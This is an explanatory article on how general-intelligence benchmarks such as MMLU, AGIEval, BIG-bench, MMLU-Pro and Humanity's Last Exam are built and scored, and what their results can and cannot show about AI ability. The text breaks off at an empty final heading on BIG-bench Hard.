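# Benchmarks of artificial general intelligence: what ARC-AGI, MMLU, BIG-bench and AGIEval measure and what they leave out

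## What is a benchmark of general intelligence, and what would a score have to show?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Many benchmarks cover a single skill, such as labelling photographs, but benchmarks of general intelligence cover a wide range of subjects or puzzles. Laboratories, journalists and policymakers treat scores on these broader tests as evidence of how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The best-known of these tests appeared between 2019 and 2026.

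| Year | Benchmark | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), later ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid |
| 2020 | MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| 2022 | BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game) | Attempt more than 200 tasks that researchers from many institutions contributed |
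| 2023 | AGIEval | Answer questions from admission and qualification exams for people |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Solve harder grid puzzles |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Work out, without instructions, how to win small interactive games |

Researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language tasks, in 2018, and the top models outscored people on it within a year. Models outscored people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. Yet the same models still fell well short of people in understanding language as a whole. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took this mismatch as a sign that the older tests left out something important, so they built MMLU from subjects that people have to study.

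### How one question becomes a score

Each question, puzzle or environment in a benchmark is an *item*. One item that Hendrycks and colleagues print as an example comes from high-school mathematics and uses made-up units: four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options A to D are 28, 21, 40 and 30. (Since 42 baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps, C is right.)

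The *prompt* is the text that the testers feed into the model. Here it begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about high-school mathematics. Two solved questions follow, each with its answer letter, then the daps question with its options, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". A language model continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The testers compare the probabilities of only the tokens A, B, C and D, and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that letter was C. The *scoring rule* gives a point if the letter matches the answer key. The *aggregate score* is the average over the 14,079 test questions, which was 43.9% for the largest version of GPT-3. Random guessing would score 25% on average, so a model that answered about a quarter of the questions correctly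 and guessed at random on the rest would be expected to get about the same score as GPT-3.

Small decisions in this process change the score. The same GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% without any solved examples in the prompt. The average also hides large differences between subjects, such as 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

A *harness* is the software that supplies a model with prompts, memory and tools during a test. For MMLU in 2020, it was little more than a script for pasting questions together. The harness matters more when the model uses tools. The model originally tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, had a calculator, and testers who leave it out may get a different score from the same model. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, therefore suggest building the calculation into the benchmark's own scoring.

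The *human baseline* is the performance of a stated group of people on the same items, and the choice of group can determine whether a model scores above or below it. Workers whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5% on MMLU. The team estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% rather than measuring it, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where that figure was available and an educated guess elsewhere. In 2020, GPT-3 scored above the Mechanical Turk workers but 46 points below the expert estimate.

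### Construct validity, contamination and saturation

A test's *construct* is the property its makers want to measure, such as reasoning or general intelligence. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects that property rather than, say, familiarity with the answer format. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

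*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. A model that has memorised an answer can get an item right without having the ability it is meant to test. Bean and colleagues consider leaks likely even where developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower way for scores to become misleading, in which everyone tries to improve on one popular benchmark and only the methods that suit it survive.

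A benchmark is *saturated* when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This differs from reaching human level, since two models can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index, $S = \exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. A value near 1 means that the benchmark cannot distinguish the leading models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on the same study, gives the rate as 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old.

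The figure of 29, however, depends on how Akhtar and colleagues compute uncertainty. They treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise distort the comparison. For a test of MMLU's size on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, their formula gives about 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With the full number of items, it gives practically zero. When they tried the full count on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than their claim that about half are saturated.

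The practical signs for MMLU agree with the index. Several frontier models score above 90%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though cost or marketing may also explain the omission.

### What should such a test measure?

Benchmark makers have worked from three different ideas of general intelligence. MMLU, BIG-bench and AGIEval use the simplest, collecting many tasks and measuring how well a system does across them. This measures *generality*, the range of tasks and domains in which a system performs at a stated level, but not other aspects of agency such as autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of goals. The makers must also choose the tasks themselves, because the idea gives no basis for deciding which subjects to include or whether law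 should count for as much as chemistry.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove that arbitrariness by including every task that a computer could pose. They surveyed expert definitions, distilled them into a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote this down as an equation:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

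The agent, $\pi$, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action. The environment, $\mu$, takes the history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and for a reward between 0 and 1. Chess can be described this way, and so can a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads, with the coins as the prize. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ over the whole future. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $\Sigma$ adds up the results for every environment in $E$.

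The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string, here a description of the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because its shortest program is about as long as the string itself. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, so an agent that assumes simple patterns will do well on average. The weight depends on the environment's complexity, not its difficulty. For example, an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

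The equation gives a low score to a specialist such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Deep Blue's $V$ is very high in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system, because $K$ is incomputable. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all shorter ones. Some of those never stop, and no general method can tell a program that will never finish from one that needs more time. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason $K$ is incomputable. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the equation as a definition, much as mathematicians define randomness without being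 able to test a sequence for every possible pattern. For a practical test, they suggest running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. $\Upsilon$ also depends on the choice of programming language (strictly, of the reference machine that runs the programs). Changing the language shifts every $K$ by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a shift of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so the score still depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

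Legg and Hutter's definition still gives a standard for judging actual benchmarks. They reviewed an earlier test, the C-Test, whose problems are letter sequences (a, d, g, j, and then m) graded by a computable measure of complexity. Their main complaint was that the test is passive, because the test-taker predicts and never acts. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU is passive in the same way.

The remaining idea is to measure *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed it with ARC in 2019.

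### From a score to a claim

Suppose a system answers 90% of MMLU's questions correctly, and someone concludes that it is generally intelligent and could do a lawyer's work. That conclusion needs a chain of three inferences:

1. **From the items to the ability tested.** The system got these questions right because it has the knowledge and problem-solving ability that the questions call for.
2. **From that ability to other tasks.** The ability also shows on tasks outside the benchmark.
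3. **From other tasks to real use.** Success on such tasks carries over to work with real clients, tools and consequences.

The approach comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane proposed that validity belongs to what people infer from a score, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts it to machine learning and lists conditions for each kind of inference. Even the claim that a system would do equally well on new questions of the same kind requires that the test items be independent of the model, that they be a random sample from one population, and that there be enough of them. MMLU easily has enough questions, but it less clearly meets the other two conditions, because students gathered its questions by hand from free online sources, where developers also find training text.

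Even if a model also does well on fresh questions, the cause of its success remains open. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that any set of observations fits several rules, which agree on every case seen so far but disagree about the next. Passing tests in law, mathematics and coding is consistent with a general ability, but equally consistent with abilities that depend on familiar formats, on overlap with the training data or on problems short enough to finish in one go. Adding more subjects in the same format does not help to distinguish these explanations. It helps to change a suspected condition, such as the format, and check whether the score drops.

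The oldest evidence on whether benchmark results carry over to other tasks comes from image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, the field's standard photograph benchmark, by following the original procedure with new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same, and rankings also held on quite different image sets. ImageNet results are therefore a much more reliable guide to which model is better than to how often a model will be right on other images. Claims that a system has reached human level are of the less reliable kind, because they depend on the score itself.

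Real use involves factors that no test item contains. Reynolds cites vendors of legal-research software who advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the software looked up its sources. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds also warns that good evidence for each inference in a chain does not add up to good evidence for the whole chain. For example, one study may test a bare model on exam questions while another tests a finished product whose output lawyers check. Even if both studies are sound and both are about "legal reasoning", the exam result may not support any of the other study's conclusions.

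One can object that this asks too much, since employers and universities use test scores that predict performance without agreeing on what intelligence is. Reynolds grants that a score can predict a particular outcome without measuring any single underlying ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tries to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, gives an example. Its audit applies Kane's scheme to a capability scale based on ten benchmarks. The scale failed on whether scores reflect the capability they claim to measure, because six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested behaved differently for models from different release years, as would be expected if newer models had seen the questions before. It passed on whether capability extends beyond the tests, because the estimates rose with release date across 757 models and tracked two outside criteria. The link with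 release date is weak support, since leaked questions would also raise scores over time, so the case rests mostly on the outside criteria. Such predictions can justify using a score for the outcomes on which someone has checked it. But general intelligence is a claim about tasks that nobody has checked yet, and for those one has to infer the ability from the score and then performance from the ability.

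## What do the exam benchmarks MMLU and AGIEval measure?

MMLU and AGIEval test language models with questions originally written for people. MMLU's questions come mostly from practice material on the internet, and AGIEval's come from official exams. A high score on either shows that a model can answer short questions with one right answer across many school and professional subjects. Whether it shows more depends on whether exams that measure people's abilities also measure a model's.

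### MMLU's questions and their average

Students collected MMLU's questions from sources such as practice tests for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admission, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They also took questions from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and some, such as psychology, appear at both high-school and professional level. One medical question describes a surgeon who ties off several blood vessels while removing a patient's thyroid. Blood tests afterwards show too little calcium, and the test-taker must work out which damaged vessel explains the results.

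Hendrycks and colleagues assembled 15,908 questions, each with four options. They set aside five per subject as solved examples for the prompt and 1,540 for adjusting a model's settings, and kept the rest for the test. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people. But the overall score is an average over questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) later sorted MMLU's questions into 14 disciplines and counted 1,763 in law and 145 in engineering. Law therefore has about twelve times the weight of engineering in MMLU's average, because the students collected more law questions.

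A standard correction removes the share of a score that blind guessing would earn:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

On this scale, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test-taker scores 1. The largest GPT-3 model scores (0.439 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.252, or about 25%.

| Test-taker | MMLU accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 model | 25.9% | 1% |
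| Amazon Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 13% |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 43.9% | 25% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 32% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% | 86% |

GPT-3 scored about twice as high as the Mechanical Turk workers on the corrected scale, compared with about a quarter higher on the raw scale. But the formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can always rule out two wrong options and then guesses will be right half the time, which the formula converts to 33%.

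UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored higher on MMLU than GPT-3, with 175 billion. Its developers had trained it on other sets of questions and answers, so training on question answering seems to raise a model's MMLU score, separately from the amount of text it has been trained on.

The expert row is the least certain, since it mixes real exam results, such as roughly 87% for professional medicine, with guesses. Even with perfect data, the 89.8% figure would describe a panel of specialists, each strong in their own subject, and probably no single person could score that high on the whole test.

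Most of the questions depend more on recall than on reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing models' scores when they answered directly with their scores when they wrote out their reasoning first, a technique called *chain of thought*. On MMLU, chain of thought raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by only 1.5 points and lowered GPT-4-Turbo's by 0.2. Both were already near the top of the scale, but Llama-3-8B, a small open model with plenty of room to improve, lost 3.9 points. Writing out the reasoning would be expected to help if the questions needed long derivations.

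### AGIEval's official exams

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, complained that it was unclear whether MMLU's questions came from professional, high-quality sources. They built their own benchmark from official exams:

- the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, in eight subjects
- the SAT, an American college admission test, and the LSAT, for admission to law school
- China's lawyer qualification and civil-service exams
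- mathematics from the GRE and from the GMAT, a business-school admission test
- problems from two American high-school mathematics competitions

AGIEval contains 20 tasks with 8,062 questions, some in English and some in Chinese. It excludes essays and other answers that need a human marker. It reuses older research datasets for much of its material, and its coverage is thinner than the list of exams suggests. The GRE and GMAT, for instance, together contribute 254 algebra word problems.

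To compare models with people, Zhong and colleagues took the marks of the average candidate and the top 1%, and rescaled them so that full marks equal 100. For the competition problems and the two Chinese professional exams, they copied human figures from the papers that introduced those datasets. But a percentage of full marks is not the same as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The SAT's scale starts at 400 out of 1,600 points, so a candidate with no right answers would still get 25 out of 100. The three sections of the LSAT all have the same human average, 56, although they test different things. The Gaokao marks presumably also include the written answers that AGIEval omits. The human figures are therefore rough, and a difference of a few points doesn't clearly show whether a model did better or worse than people.

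The table shows some of GPT-4's results when Zhong and colleagues asked it to reason step by step and gave it no solved examples.

| Task | Average candidate | Top candidates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 66 | 94 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao English | 69 | 91 | 92.5 |
| LSAT reading | 56 | 91 | 85.1 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 80.6 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 34.4 |
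| Competition mathematics | 40 | 90 | 47.7 |
| Gaokao physics | 71 | 94 | 45.5 |
| Chinese lawyer exam, knowledge questions | 71 | 78 | 31.9 |
| Gaokao mathematics, fill in the answer | 73 | 96 | 15.3 |
| Average of all tasks | 67 | 91 | 58.4 |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 surpassed the average person on the SAT, the LSAT and mathematics competitions. The SAT result is solid. The LSAT result is true of the exam as a whole, but GPT-4 scored very poorly on analytical reasoning, where candidates have to work out, for example, which books can go on which shelf under a list of rules. The competition result depends on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 47.7% in the setting shown above, compared with the human figure of 40%, but it scored 35.7% without step-by-step reasoning and only 25.3% with both reasoning and solved examples.

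To see why models failed, expert annotators read 100 wrong answers per task from ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4. ChatGPT had usually understood the question but made a mistake in its deduction. In one puzzle, the rules implied that Kevin, who led a morning session, had to lead on the same day as Rebecca. ChatGPT wrongly concluded that Rebecca's session must also be in the morning.

GPT-4's highest average in any of the four settings was 61.3%. That was in 2023, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. They still help show whether exam scores mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

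### Should AI tests borrow human exams?

Zhong and colleagues favour official exams because institutions already accept them as standards of human ability. About 12 million people sit the Gaokao each year and 1.7 million the SAT, and the results decide who enters a university or a profession. One could add that exam boards have long experience in removing ambiguous questions, and that universities can check whether applicants with high marks go on to do well. A new AI benchmark has none of these advantages at first.

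However, all of this evidence comes from people. Law schools use the LSAT because applicants who do well on it also tend to do well at things it doesn't test, such as drafting a contract or keeping up with a year of reading. The exam predicts these other abilities because they go together in people, who have broadly similar brains and schooling and learn easy things before hard ones. A language model gets its abilities differently, from predicting enormous amounts of text and from later training. The abilities may go together in models too, but showing this requires evidence from models.

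Exams also leave out abilities that every candidate has, because a question everyone gets right doesn't help rank applicants. No bar exam tests whether a future lawyer can remember a conversation from the same morning or notice that a page is missing from a file. An examiner can safely assume that a person has these abilities, but a model may lack them.

The early results show a mix of strengths and weaknesses that would be odd in a person. GPT-3 scored 47.4% on college medicine but 29.9% on elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could spell out PEMDAS, the acronym American pupils learn for the order of arithmetic operations, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. GPT-4 scored 95% on SAT mathematics but 15.3% on the Gaokao mathematics questions where it had to supply the answer itself. The Gaokao is harder and its questions were in Chinese, which accounts for some of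 this gap. But GPT-4 scored 50.7% on the multiple-choice mathematics questions from the same exam, so difficulty and language are unlikely to explain all of it.

Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the SAT's English questions without the accompanying passages. It still got 51.0% right, and 63.6% after seeing five solved examples, compared with 88.8% with the passages. It must have relied on background knowledge, clues in the wording of the options or having seen the exam in training, so a score on these questions only partly measures reading.

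One reply is that models' abilities become less uneven as the models improve. That may well be right, and it can be checked by computing correlations between benchmarks across many models. Another reply is that an exam need not predict anything if its content is what the user wants. Someone who needs a system to answer textbook questions on pharmacology can learn a lot from how well it answers them on a test. This justifies using MMLU to test broad academic knowledge, but it doesn't justify inferring general intelligence from an exam score.

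### MMLU-Pro: harder questions and more options

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. Over a year later, Wang and colleagues found that most of the newest leading models still scored 86% to 87%. GPT-4o gained more than ten points over its predecessors on a separate mathematics benchmark but only about one on MMLU. A one-point lead was also smaller than the four or five points by which rewording the prompt typically changed a score. MMLU thus stopped separating the leading models between March 2023 and mid-2024, even though they were still improving. Scores then rose slowly, held back partly by errors in the answer key, and passed 90% by January 2025.

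Wang and colleagues repaired the test in three steps. First, they ran eight small open models on MMLU and deleted every question that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42%, including 57% of those in history but only 16% of those in mathematics. Next, they added science and engineering problems from a study website and two research datasets. Finally, they had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options to bring each question's total to ten where possible, and experts checked that these options were wrong. The finished benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines.

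Scores dropped by between 16 and 33 points. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, went from 88.7% to 72.6%, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from about one point to nine. It is tempting to put the drop down to fewer lucky guesses, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. MMLU-Pro's questions have 9.47 options on average, so blind guessing earns about 11%. After correction for chance on both tests, GPT-4o still falls by 16 points, from 85% to 69%. The correction matters somewhat more for weak models. For Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, it reduces the drop from 29 points to 24. (Extra options also hurt a model that half-knows the answer and picks by elimination, and the formula doesn't capture that.)

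Most of the drop must therefore come from the change in the questions, and the new questions require a different mix of abilities. Chain of thought, which hardly mattered on MMLU, raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro from 53.5% to 72.6%. Experts examined 120 of its remaining errors and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. MMLU-Pro thus measures multi-step problem-solving much more than MMLU does, so a model's drop in score between the two is a poor measure of how much MMLU overstated its ability.

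The 72.6% figure dates from 2024 and does not show how current models perform. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) introduces MMLU-Robust, which adds further plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro's questions. Adding options makes a test harder but leaves the range of abilities it covers largely unchanged.

### Humanity's Last Exam: only questions that models failed

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, offered $500,000 in prizes for expert questions that the best models could not answer correctly. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries took part. One accepted question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short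 answer.

Several leading models had to fail a question before it went to human reviewers. For multiple-choice questions, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and two rounds of expert review cut these to 2,500. The first published scores were therefore low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images.

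Phan and colleagues describe these results as a significant gap between models and human experts, but grant that the low scores are "partially by design". This concession considerably weakens their claim, because a test that keeps only the questions models fail will give those models low scores whether they are far behind experts or nearly level with them. The number of attempts it took to write the questions is arguably better evidence of the models' ability in late 2024 than the scores are. Roughly four in five attempts to write a question that the models couldn't answer failed, though some attempts were presumably rewrites of the same question. Human experts would also score poorly on a test like this, since each of them knows only a small fraction of its more than 100 subjects.

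The selection also makes small gains hard to interpret. A model with a one-in-five chance of answering a certain question correctly will get it wrong during screening four times out of five. If the question is accepted, the same model can expect to score 20% on it later without having improved. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Models used in the screening also start at a disadvantage against models that were not, and a question with a wrong answer key passes easily because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Large gains on the fixed set of questions are much better evidence of progress, at least on questions of this kind.

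Researchers disagree about what kind of progress that would be. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, count Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks on which models have since made breakthroughs, so the early scores are out of date. They attribute these gains, like those on MMLU, to scale rather than new ways of reasoning, and argue that most current tests measure *crystallized intelligence*, the ability to apply memorised skills to familiar problems. This fits the chain-of-thought results on MMLU well, but it fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because models that reason at length before answering did best from the start, scoring 6.6% to 13.4% while the others scored 2.7% to 4.6%. The screening may have exaggerated that difference if it relied more on the lower-scoring models.

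Phan and colleagues thought models might score above 50% by the end of 2025. They wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence or the ability to do research autonomously.

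## What does BIG-bench's large collection of tasks measure?

Exams contain only the kinds of questions that examiners already ask people. To test language models on more than that, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere invited anyone to propose a task. Contributors submitted tasks to a public code repository, reviewers discussed them publicly, and everyone with an accepted task became an author. The resulting benchmark, BIG-bench, had 204 tasks and 444 authors from 132 institutions when it was released in June 2022, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022).

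Reviewers judged tasks by ten criteria. A news report, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, lists three of them: a task had to make sense to people, it had to be beyond current models, and memorising the internet should not be enough to solve it. Task files also carry a canary string, a unique code that helps developers keep the files out of training data. Most tasks are lists of questions with either answer options or a target answer. Others are small programs that exchange several messages with the model, as in a game of twenty questions.

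The tasks have little in common. In one, the model reads a chess position as text and has to find the move that gives checkmate. In another, it guesses a film from a row of emojis. In a third, it answers multiple-choice questions on Hindu mythology.

### Human raters and the overall score

A team of human raters, who could search the internet, also attempted the tasks. No model beat the best rater on any task, but the best model beat the average rater on some. On Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76%, the average rater 61% and the best rater 100%. The best rater can be a different person on each task, so the best-rater score, like the expert estimate for MMLU, reflects the performance of a panel rather than an individual. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes human experts evaluating every task, but *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*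 (2023) mentions tasks without any human baseline.

Tasks with different scoring rules need a common scale before anyone can average them. For each task, BIG-bench sets one raw score that counts as poor, such as chance, and one that counts as excellent:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{poor score}}{\text{excellent score} - \text{poor score}}$$

The overall score is the average of these normalised scores, so every task has equal weight however many questions it contains. If 25% counted as poor and 100% as excellent on the Hindu mythology task, the best model's 76% would become a normalised score of 68. If 80% counted as excellent, the same answers would score 93. The overall score depends on about 200 separate judgements of what counts as excellent.

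### Steady gains and sudden jumps

Larger models generally did better. The average score of BIG-G, a family of Google models, on multiple-choice tasks rose modestly, from nearly 33% at a few million parameters to around 42% at over a hundred billion, a more than ten-thousandfold increase in size. Larger models were also better *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers were closer to how often those answers were right, though even the largest remained poorly calibrated.

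Social bias sometimes got worse as models got larger. Some questions describe two people without enough information to tell which one did something, so the right answer is that nobody can know. On these questions, larger models could be more likely to choose the person who fitted a stereotype.

The average gain hides very different patterns on individual tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand:

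| Pattern as models grow | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 | General knowledge, unit conversion |
| Near chance, then a jump | 67 | Unscrambling words, guessing films from emojis |
| Near chance at every size | 45 | Checkmate in one move, sudoku |
| Other, such as noisy results or a decline | 40 | Spelling bee, movie recommendation |

GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose similarly at 68 billion.

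BIG-bench's organisers thought that tasks on which performance improved steadily as models grew mostly depended on knowledge, while sudden jumps often came from tasks with several steps or from brittle scoring rules. Wei and colleagues' sorting of the tasks supports the claim about knowledge only loosely. Jumps were most common in tasks that contributors had labelled with terms such as analogical reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding, and relatively rare in arithmetic and mathematics. They concluded there was no clear trend.

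Model size was not the only factor in performance. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

### Does a jump in the score mean a jump in ability?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps in score as models get larger come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

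| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A rule that gives a point only for a perfect answer shows almost nothing at 50% and near-mastery at 99%. Counting wrong tokens shows progress all along. (Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.)

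Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.1% chance of a perfect answer will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will seem to have no ability at all. The choice of models also affects how sudden a jump looks. Of the 67 tasks with jumps, 42 first rose above chance with PaLM, which came in only three sizes, each about eight times larger than the one before. That is too few sizes to tell a sudden jump from a steep but steady rise.

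Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often than chance. The team also created jumps where nobody had reported any, for example by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

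"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the jumps in a hand-labelled list of sudden improvements with model size on BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This is weak evidence that the scoring rules caused the jumps, because most jumps would occur under those rules anyway if most tasks used them. The paper's re-scoring of LaMDA's answers is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice scoring, the jump vanished under the *Brier score*, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

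Their other statistical test can miss an obvious jump in performance. It divides the total change in performance by the median step between neighbouring model sizes, so a single large step should give a high value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump even though the last step is 70 points.

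Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They found that on six BIG-bench tasks with jumps, the probability small models gave to the right answers was already rising with model size while their scores stayed near chance. But the jumps remained when they used scoring rules that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations weaken that evidence, since scores under two of the standard partial-credit rules also fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

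Later work gives stronger evidence that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for the Brier score, which is continuous, as well as for accuracy, which contradicts the idea that continuous scoring always removes the effect. The result is evidence of a threshold, but performance could still climb gradually after it.

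*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes repeated training runs on addition that differed only in their random starting conditions. The results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the clusters. However, models trained on one narrow task are weak evidence about large general models.

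A smooth score can also fail to measure the ability being tested. On BIG-bench's word-unscrambling task, counting the tokens that need correction gives partial credit for nearly right words, which are still wrong answers. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that this count barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated only weakly with correct answers.

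The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who needs correct sums gains a great deal when a model goes from 0.1% to 90%, even if its accuracy per token has risen smoothly. Someone who wants to forecast what the next model can do should use a continuous score, which often shows progress before the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a jump on a BIG-bench task is not, by itself, evidence that a model has suddenly acquired a new ability, but they say that large models may have real emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

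### BIG-bench Hard and chain of thought

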